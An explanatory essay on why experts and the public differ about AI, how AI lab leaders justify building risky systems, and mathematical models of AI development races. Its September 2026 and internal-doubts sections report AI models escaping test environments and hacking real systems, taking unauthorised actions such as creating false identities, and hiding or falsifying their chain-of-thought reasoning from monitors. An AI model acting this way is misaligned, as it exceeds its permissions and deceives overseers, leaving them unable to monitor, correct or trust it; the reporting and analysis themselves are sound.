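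This pattern is easier to explain if optimists choose to go into AI than if long experience or accumulated wealth makes people hopeful. But young experts may have learnt their optimism from teachers and classmates within a year or two, and pessimists may have left the field before they reached 45. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to survey students before they chose a subject and again some years later.

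Hope leads some people to work on AI, but safety researchers often do so because they are afraid of it. Half of the practitioners in Loakman and Lin's study expected AI to do society more harm than good but still worked on it. Loakman and Lin suggest that some stay to steer AI towards better uses.

### Is it distrust of companies?

Distrust of AI companies cannot by itself explain why the public is less hopeful about AI than experts are, because experts share that distrust. Most Americans distrust the companies' leaders, which gives them a reason to expect harm from the products. But in Pew's survey, 60% of university experts and 59% of the public had little confidence in the companies. Even so, 55% of these experts expected AI to have a positive impact, compared with 17% of the public.

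Distrust of AI companies could still matter more to the public than to experts. A scientist who uses AI to study proteins may expect good results whatever a chatbot company does, while an office worker may think her future depends on what a few companies decide. In its survey, Pew did not ask people how much their view of companies affected their view of AI.

### Different harms, or different benefits?

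The public and experts worry about some different things. In Pew's survey, 56% of the public and 25% of experts were extremely or very concerned about job losses, while 57% of the public and 37% of experts were that concerned about people losing touch with one another. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters thought society-wide risks were more likely and more serious than AI experts did. Films may also shape what people imagine. Communications of the ACM describes research at the University of Texas at Austin in which people who thought films and television showed AI realistically were more likely to picture apocalyptic robots than AI taking over jobs.

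*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a UCL survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, found that researchers and the public ranked AI's risks similarly and disagreed more about its benefits. Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Like voters, researchers can think extinction possible and still rank other dangers higher. Loakman and Lin's two groups also agreed that AI did the most damage to the reliability of information.

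Experts and the public sometimes expect the same event but disagree about how bad it would be. In the German study, experts thought it somewhat more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs. But experts rated this outcome at +3, close to neutral, while the public rated it at −34. Experts may be thinking of the dull work that people would no longer have to do, while members of the public may be thinking of their immediate income.

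Experts and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. They were 15 points apart on whether AI was very likely to cause major harm, but 57 points apart on whether it was very likely to make people more productive. The public was most hopeful about medical care, which 44% expected AI to improve, compared with 84% of experts.

The German ratings allow a rough estimate of how much each kind of disagreement matters. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts how positively people view AI overall from the risks and benefits they see. For the public, each extra point of benefit raised the overall rating by 0.703 points, and each extra point of risk lowered it by 0.361. The experts' average benefit rating was 20.5 points higher than the public's, and their average risk rating 15.4 points lower. With the public's own weights, these differences are worth:

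- benefit: 20.5 × 0.703 ≈ 14 points
- risk: 15.4 × 0.361 ≈ 6 points

Seeing more benefit therefore accounts for more than twice as much of the experts' optimism as seeing less risk. The two effects add up to 20 points, slightly more than the actual gap of 16. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* instead emphasises that experts give risk less weight when they form an overall view, but this difference explains none of the gap. If the public saw the same risks and benefits as the experts but kept its own weights, the formula would put its overall rating at about zero, a little above the experts' −4. The estimate is rough, because people who like AI may rate its benefits highly for that reason alone.

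The public may have low expectations of AI partly because people doubt that the benefits will reach them. In the King's College London survey, 65% of the public thought AI's economic gains would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and most employers and students agreed. Someone who expects AI to make the country richer, but not her, could reasonably call its impact negative. But many people doubt there will be gains. In Pew's survey, 45% of the public thought AI was unlikely to make people more productive at all, compared with only 6% of experts.

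## How do the people building AI justify the risk they describe?

The heads of the leading AI developers mostly defend their work by saying that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so it had better be someone careful. Some of them also put the odds of disaster at 10% or more, though they don't all mean the same disaster.

### The estimates and what they cover

| Who | When | Figure | What it refers to |
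|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |

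Legg and Hubinger were talking about extinction, while Musk and Amodei described something vaguer that people might survive. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), he said he hated the term and answered in his own words. He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well". That leaves nothing for a mixed outcome, so he was probably dividing the future roughly into good and bad rather than forecasting a particular event. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for Nate Soares's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes an earlier interview in which Amodei gave 10% to 25% for a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization".

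Musk gave his figure while xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion (Fortune, 2024). The following July he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but described himself as an optimist.

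Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

Other technology leaders see little danger of extinction. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collected their statements in December 2024. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the danger as "complete B.S.", according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. These people don't think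 they are gambling with human survival, so they don't have to justify it. But their remarks are getting old, and when Zuckerberg played down existential risk in April 2024, he was talking only about systems developers would work on in the next year.

### September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

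In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said he expected AI to drive more and more of its own development within a few years. He also reported that OpenAI's main method of checking its models, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts (its chain of thought), was becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing anything down, and they are getting better at manipulating what they do write. Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until governments or auditors could enforce shared safety standards.

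Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He argued that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

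Within a day Hubinger publicly agreed with him and gave his estimate of more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*).

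Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). A very similar resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives two reasons for the difference. Americans had already turned against the data centres that AI companies were building, and a claim can seem more plausible simply because people keep seeing it. Repetition can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

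Politicians reacted at once. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked by the replies from Coxon's colleagues than by the resignation, and he criticized those replies in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In Quinnipiac's polls, though, views of AI's effect on daily life had hardly changed since March.

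The following weekend Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

### Doubts inside the companies

The September warnings came from a few named people. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. According to these sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain. Some have hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people checking it.

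Staff disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can fix the problem, some would keep future models inside the companies, and others would stop training new ones. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the danger was, and some feared these executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

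Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what share of staff at either company feels this way, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But their account fits what Pachocki and Hubinger had said under their own names. Anthropic's reply is a fair objection to one of the proposed remedies, since the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released either.

### Is the talk of doom marketing?

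Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to invite regulation that only large companies could afford. The timing gives some support to this suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes two weeks in mid-2026 in which both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed to sell shares to the public. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

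The founders' early emails, many of which became public through a lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, are good evidence against the simplest version of this charge. In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the new project. That November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI began as a non-profit with nothing to sell. Amodei had worked on AI's risks by 2016, about five years before he and his colleagues founded Anthropic.

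The emails aren't perfect evidence. Altman was writing to Musk, a rich potential backer who had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat the year before, so he had a reason to sound worried even in private. There was also a commercial motive quite early on. According to OpenAI, Musk registered a company in September 2017, intending it to become OpenAI's new for-profit structure. But Altman had already described superhuman AI as a mortal danger on his public blog in February 2015, when most people thought less of anyone who raised the idea.

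Most leaders of the biggest technology companies play down the fear of extinction, though we would expect them to spread it if it sold AI. Altman also talked about extinction less as OpenAI grew, at least until 2026. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that when he testified to Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and other dangers but left out extinction. This looks more like avoiding an awkward subject than exploiting it.

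Some people who warn about AI risk have also given up money to do so. Coxon told Axios that he resigned two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still had shares in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI of recklessness, which was unlikely to raise their value.

A company can be sincere about the danger and still act in its own interest. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says technology companies often take one position in public and pay lobbyists to work against it. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. This is a better criticism than accusing companies of inventing their fear, because anyone can check it against what the companies do. Neither criticism affects whether AI is actually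 dangerous, which depends on how the systems behave.

### "Someone else will build it"

Altman put this argument to Musk in an email of 25 May 2015. He had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk used similar reasoning ten years later to explain why he had entered the race himself: he could be "a spectator or a participant". As an argument, it runs:

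1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. Our taking part won't make it arrive sooner or make it more dangerous.
3. So we add nothing to the danger by taking part.

Some evidence supports the first step. In early 2026 Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms for using its models, and hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic lost a customer, but the department still got AI from a competitor.

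The second step is much weaker, and OpenAI's history is evidence against it. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's researchers "massive counteroffers", and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk told his colleagues to do whatever it took to hire the best people, or DeepMind would beat them. OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT, some of its staff left to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI. This left Google with three serious rivals, all led by people who had worried about the danger of a race. Progress would probably have been slower without them.

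Defenders can reply that computing power drives progress more than any one company does. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries people make while training on larger computers. If he is right, OpenAI may have brought powerful AI forward by only a few years. And if a leading developer closed tomorrow, its rivals would hire its staff and carry on with methods that everybody now knows. The argument therefore justifies staying in the race better than it justifies having entered it.

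### "Better us than someone careless"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the danger of AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice". He says a careful company at the front can make a safer product and, by succeeding commercially, push others to copy its precautions, which he calls a "race to the top".

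This argument needs the company to be more careful than its rivals, to have a real chance of leading, and not to make the others hurry too much. Suppose that the existing developers would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe. A new company has a one-in-five chance of coming first, and would cut the danger to 10% if it did. The overall risk is then:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%

The company has made the world a little safer. But if its arrival makes its rivals rush, and so raises the risk from them to 23%, the total is:

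0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 23% = 20.4%

Now everyone would have been safer without it, although it is twice as careful as anyone else. The break-even point is 22.5%, so even a modest effect on its rivals is enough to cancel the benefit. (Formal race models treat that effect in more detail.)

Every developer can also claim to be the most careful. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that by 2017 two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, also feared that Musk would end up with "unilateral absolute control" over advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and presented their company as the more responsible one. At most one developer can be the most careful, so most of those who believe they are must be wrong.

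The best reply is that a developer only has to be more careful than whoever would take its place, so several companies could meet the standard at once. But outsiders need more than a company's word that it meets the standard, and the evidence is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create false identities online. Most were by one of Anthropic's models and only two involved one of OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). One set of tests can't settle which company is safer, but these results don't support the idea that the company with the most cautious reputation has the best-behaved models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere but objects to letting the company that is winning the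 race help write the rules.

### "Safety research needs the most capable models"

Researchers can't study how a system misbehaves before it exists, and a method that controls a weak model may fail on a strong one. Pachocki adds that progress on safety has usually come with progress in AI generally. His examples are training models on human ratings of their answers and reading models' chains of thought. The second became possible only once developers had built models that reason in words.

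Both examples also show a downside. Human ratings made early chatbots follow instructions well enough to sell, which brought more money into the AI race. The chain of thought let researchers see a model's reasoning, but Pachocki says they can see it less clearly as models improve. If each new generation of models weakens the tools researchers developed on the last, safety work may never catch up with the models.

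Studying capable models also doesn't require building better ones quickly. Researchers would have plenty to study if every developer stopped at today's level, and the UK institute learns a good deal from models it did not make. Defenders can fairly answer that outsiders usually get access only after training is over, while a developer's own staff can change how it trains the next model. That is a good reason for safety researchers to work at these companies, but not for the companies to hurry. Pachocki himself wants to combine safety work with a slower pace.

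He thinks defence is a better reason to move fast, because criminals and rogue AI agents will attack computer systems and people will need powerful, trustworthy AI to protect them. This argument is persuasive for finding security holes now, while there is still time to close them. It is less persuasive for building much smarter models, because the defenders would have to trust a system that nobody yet knows how to check.

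### "The benefits outweigh the risk"

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that doctors learnt to cure a few years later, so Amodei knows that people can die when a cure is delayed. The argument is that AI's benefits outweigh its harms when each is weighted by its probability.

Even if that is true, it supports building AI at some point, and says little about how fast. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that each year of delay costs 30 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, a one-year delay saves lives on balance if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than:

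30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore accept a year's delay if it would bring the risk down to 9.6%, even without counting future generations. Defenders can answer that a delay reduces the risk only if researchers use the time well and less careful rivals don't use it to catch up. Amodei now seems to accept the main argument for delay, since he still expects these benefits but wants developers to slow down.

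The doubts Mills reported raise another problem. If the strongest models are too dangerous to release, the public will share the risk they pose but receive only the benefits that the companies choose to pass on.

### "China will not pause"

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on the day Coxon resigned that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't". He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead in AI. Amodei makes a milder version of the argument, that refusing to build AI might leave it to authoritarian powers.

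How much risk competition with China justifies depends on the size of the American lead. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was "several years behind" in producing the most advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for powerful AI would probably fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If so, the US could slow down for some months without losing its lead. Estimates of that lead can also change suspiciously fast. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who favours racing China, said in 2024 that the US was two or three years ahead, and about six months later said it was falling behind.

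Critics also doubt that China explains why these companies exist. *Making Sense of the Death Race* notes that OpenAI's founders did not cite China at the start. Their emails from 2015 and 2016 support this, as the rival they feared was DeepMind, in London. Coxon told Axios that inside Anthropic there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about China and OpenAI, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

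Supporters of the argument can reply that a lead in chips is not the same as a lead in AI, that a lead is easier to lose than to regain, and that nobody has shown how to verify a Chinese pause. These are serious problems for a long halt by one country, but they are weaker reasons for American companies to race one another, which accounts for much of the pressure Coxon described. China would not necessarily refuse to negotiate, either. Peng Zhang, the head of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. His signature doesn't commit the Chinese government, but a Chinese developer who wants to slow down can point to Bessent's words as proof that the Americans won't.

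## Why would a developer accept more danger in order to win a race?

A developer that slows down in a race lowers its chance of winning but still faces most of the danger from its rivals. Each developer can therefore have good reason to take risks that all of them would rather avoid. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

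Researchers have built mathematical models of this problem. The models can't predict what a particular company will do, but they help show what makes a race dangerous and how much each cause matters.

### The simplest race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later researchers have built on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

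The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every bit of safety costs a team some speed. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team's payoff is:

- 1 if it wins and there is no disaster
- 1 − *e* if a rival wins and there is no disaster
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it

Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

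Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the most capable team leads the second by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It has two options:

- overtake, and get a payoff of about *s* − Δ
- stay behind, and get (1 − *e*)*s*

Overtaking is better if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* without losing the race, but no further. Since safety can't exceed 1:

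winner's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*

If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, the lead is 0.3. The winner's safety is then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but its payoff would be no better than the 0.3 it gets by losing (0.5 × 0.6). If enmity were 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would rise to 70%. If enmity were 0.3 or less, the leader could choose complete safety.

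The leading team in this example may be cautious, but it cuts its precautions because a rival that hates losing would otherwise cut its own and win. The more capable team would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution, so the race adds danger without changing the winner.

### How much danger on average?

To find the average risk for two teams, we weight the risk at each possible lead by how likely that lead is:

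risk = ∫ (1 − Δ/*e*) × 2(μ − Δ)/μ² dΔ

with Δ running from 0 to *e*, or to μ if that is smaller. Three cases show how this works.

- **μ = 1, *e* = 1.** Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are 1/3 apart on average. The winner's average safety is therefore 1/3, and the risk of disaster is 2/3.
- **μ = 1, *e* = 0.5.** The lead is more than 0.5 in a quarter of races, and the winner is then completely safe. In the other three quarters the risk averages 5/9, so the overall risk is 3/4 × 5/9 = 5/12, or about 42%.
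- **μ = 4, *e* = 1.** The lead is more than 1 in 9/16 of races. In the other 7/16 the risk averages about 52%, so the overall risk is about 23%.

These results agree with the general formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for *n* teams when μ is at least as large as *e*:

risk = 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ)

The third case is safer because it has a higher μ, which measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up even the largest possible gap in ability. When μ is 4, the team can make up only a quarter of the largest possible gap, so it gains less from recklessness.

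In the first case, each team's average payoff is 1/6, because it wins half the time and its AI is then safe a third of the time. If both teams could commit to complete safety, each would get 1/2, three times as much, but neither can achieve this alone.

An enmity of 1 is extreme, since few people would think a rival's success as bad as the end of the world. But the risk is substantial even when enmity is low. When μ = 1 and teams mind losing only a tenth as much as they mind a disaster (*e* = 0.1), the formula gives a risk of 9.7%. That is close to what some AI leaders estimate, but the match may be a coincidence, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for real companies.

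Developers could lower enmity by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a promise by every company to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and all the teams value those donations as highly as winning the money themselves. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5, and the risk falls from 2/3 to 5/12. But a company with the most powerful technology in the world might be able to ignore its promise.

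### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. In one version, each team knows only its own capability. In another, no team knows even that. The second is less strange than it sounds, because a company may know how many researchers and chips it has without knowing how hard the problem is. Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

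| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. In the last row, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak (below 2 on the scale of 0 to 4). A weak team can win only if its rival is weak too, which happens in a quarter of races. When both teams know both capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the race is close, which happens in 44% of races. Even two very strong teams will take risks if they can see that they are level, although each would have been safe if it had known only its own capability.

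In the middle row, however, sharing information makes the race safer than if each team knows only its own capability, because a leader can see when it is far enough ahead to be careful. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that this benefit often outweighs the added danger from sharing information. It added luck to the model, so that the stronger competitor is likelier to win but not certain to. Public knowledge was then more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead was nearly enough to decide the race.

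They give the American atomic bomb project as an example of the harm that ignorance can do. Fear of a German bomb drove the project, and Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. AI companies today know only part of what their rivals can do, because they can test their rivals' public models but not the stronger ones their rivals use only internally.

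Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. When all capabilities are public and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83% if μ is 1, and from 23% to 45% if μ is 4. But when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal (μ = 10), the same change lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be a strong team that takes no risks.

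### Three reasons to hurry

Enmity combines several motives in one number. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) separates the incentive to hurry into impatience, the hazard externality and the contest for a prize.

Gan's model follows three companies through a "takeoff", from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A larger share gets the company through the takeoff sooner but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a large commercial prize, and a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

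Would a company accept one more month of delay? That depends on how much the delay reduces the hazard, which is danger that adds up over time. (A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe.) The reduction has to be large enough to outweigh all three reasons to hurry:

| Reason to hurry | Why it matters to the company | Cut in hazard it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | Profits that come later are worth less | 0.25% |
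| Hazard externality | Its speed endangers three companies, but it counts only its own loss | 0.50% |
| Contest | A month's lead takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize | 7.5% |
| Total | | 8.25% |

The first figure comes from a discount rate of 3% a year, or 0.25% a month. If the three companies decided together, they would accept a month's delay that cut the hazard by more than 0.25%. A company deciding alone counts only a third of the loss its speed causes the industry, so the cut would have to exceed 0.75%.

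The contest adds the rest. In Gan's main scenario, the prize makes up half of what the industry is worth at the end, and each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. The general formula for *N* companies is:

required cut = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) is how strongly a lead affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%, or 33 times what the companies would require if they decided together.

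The difference in speed is correspondingly large:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a company that spends almost nothing on capability reaches the end of the takeoff in less than six years. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% therefore delays the end by only about four months.

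The common rule is the one that would be best for the three companies. Gan does not count the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else, or what customers would gain from better AI. Counting the deaths of billions of people would presumably make the case for delay stronger.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

The chance of catastrophe is 75% when companies race and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. How much of that gap the contest accounts for depends on the order in which we make two changes. If we remove the contest first, the risk falls to 12%, so the contest accounts for 91% of the gap. If we first make each company count the whole loss that its speed causes, the risk falls to 33%. Removing the contest after that lowers it to 6%, so the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the contest's share across the two orders is 65%.

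The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the harm will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its odds of winning. Either cause would be much less harmful without the other, so no single percentage is the contest's true share.

One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows down to the pace of the common rule, the other two still spend 35% of their computing power on capability, down from 50%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 points to 57%, only 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. This supports the developers who say that stopping alone would not solve the problem. But the reduction would still greatly benefit everyone else, even if the company lost the prize.

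Devoting more computing power to safety also reduces risk less during a race. If each company raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to 54%, because the companies respond by racing faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

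Open publication, however, would slow the companies to the pace they would keep under the common rule. If they all published every finding about capability immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Any research would also advance all three companies together and increase the danger, so each would weigh speed against safety as the industry as a whole would. This differs from public information in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team can see how far ahead its rival is but can't use what the rival has learnt.

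In practice, companies would be tempted to publish late or keep their best ideas private, and either would partly restore the race. Published findings would also reach criminals and foreign competitors. Gan leaves foreign competitors out of the model.

### How far to trust these numbers

The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months are both assumptions. They come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that gives them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability, and then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. Gan's model therefore takes the 18 months as an input and produces the 69 months as a result.

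This also affects the contest's share of the gap, because Gan in effect attributes to the contest whatever speed impatience and the externality can't explain. If the danger is smaller, those two can explain more of the speed. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second and 44% on average. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and the externality alone would make companies race at the assumed speed or faster.

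The typical researcher's estimate of 5% to 10% is below that threshold. Gan replies that the model's figure should be higher than such estimates because it applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens. That is a fair point, but the main cause is still uncertain. If the danger is fairly small, companies may be racing mostly because other people bear most of the risk, and making the prize less decisive would then do less to slow them.

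The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. When Gan assumed a takeoff of 36 months, which a common rule would lengthen to 84, the rule was still far safer than a race.

But the companies in the model choose one pace and keep to it, so they can't slow down when they see a rival slow down. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the 2013 model has a similar limitation, and companies that can watch and respond to rivals may find restraint easier.

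### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They found that when the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

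Their most surprising result is that beyond a certain number of companies, each will race even though it expects to lose by winning. Suppose that safe victory is worth 60 to a company, a disaster costs it 100 whoever causes it, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Winning is then worth:

0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20

The company would be better off if nobody built the technology. But if its rivals will build it anyway, staying out is worth −50, because the company suffers in a disaster and gains nothing otherwise. If it enters and has a one-in-three chance of winning, it can expect:

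0.5 × (1/3 × 60) − 0.5 × 100 = −40

So the developer enters, and it would do so even if its entry raised the chance of disaster from 50% to 58%, because its payoff would still be slightly above −50. Wioletta Dziuda, who teaches at the UChicago Harris public policy school, explains in the school's account of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026) that companies exposed to the disaster either way "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

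This can explain why the head of a company might sincerely call AI a mortal danger while building it and asking the government to regulate it. A rule that slows every company removes the danger that rivals pose, which a company can't do by slowing down alone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita notes that a company could want such rules for its own benefit rather than the public's.

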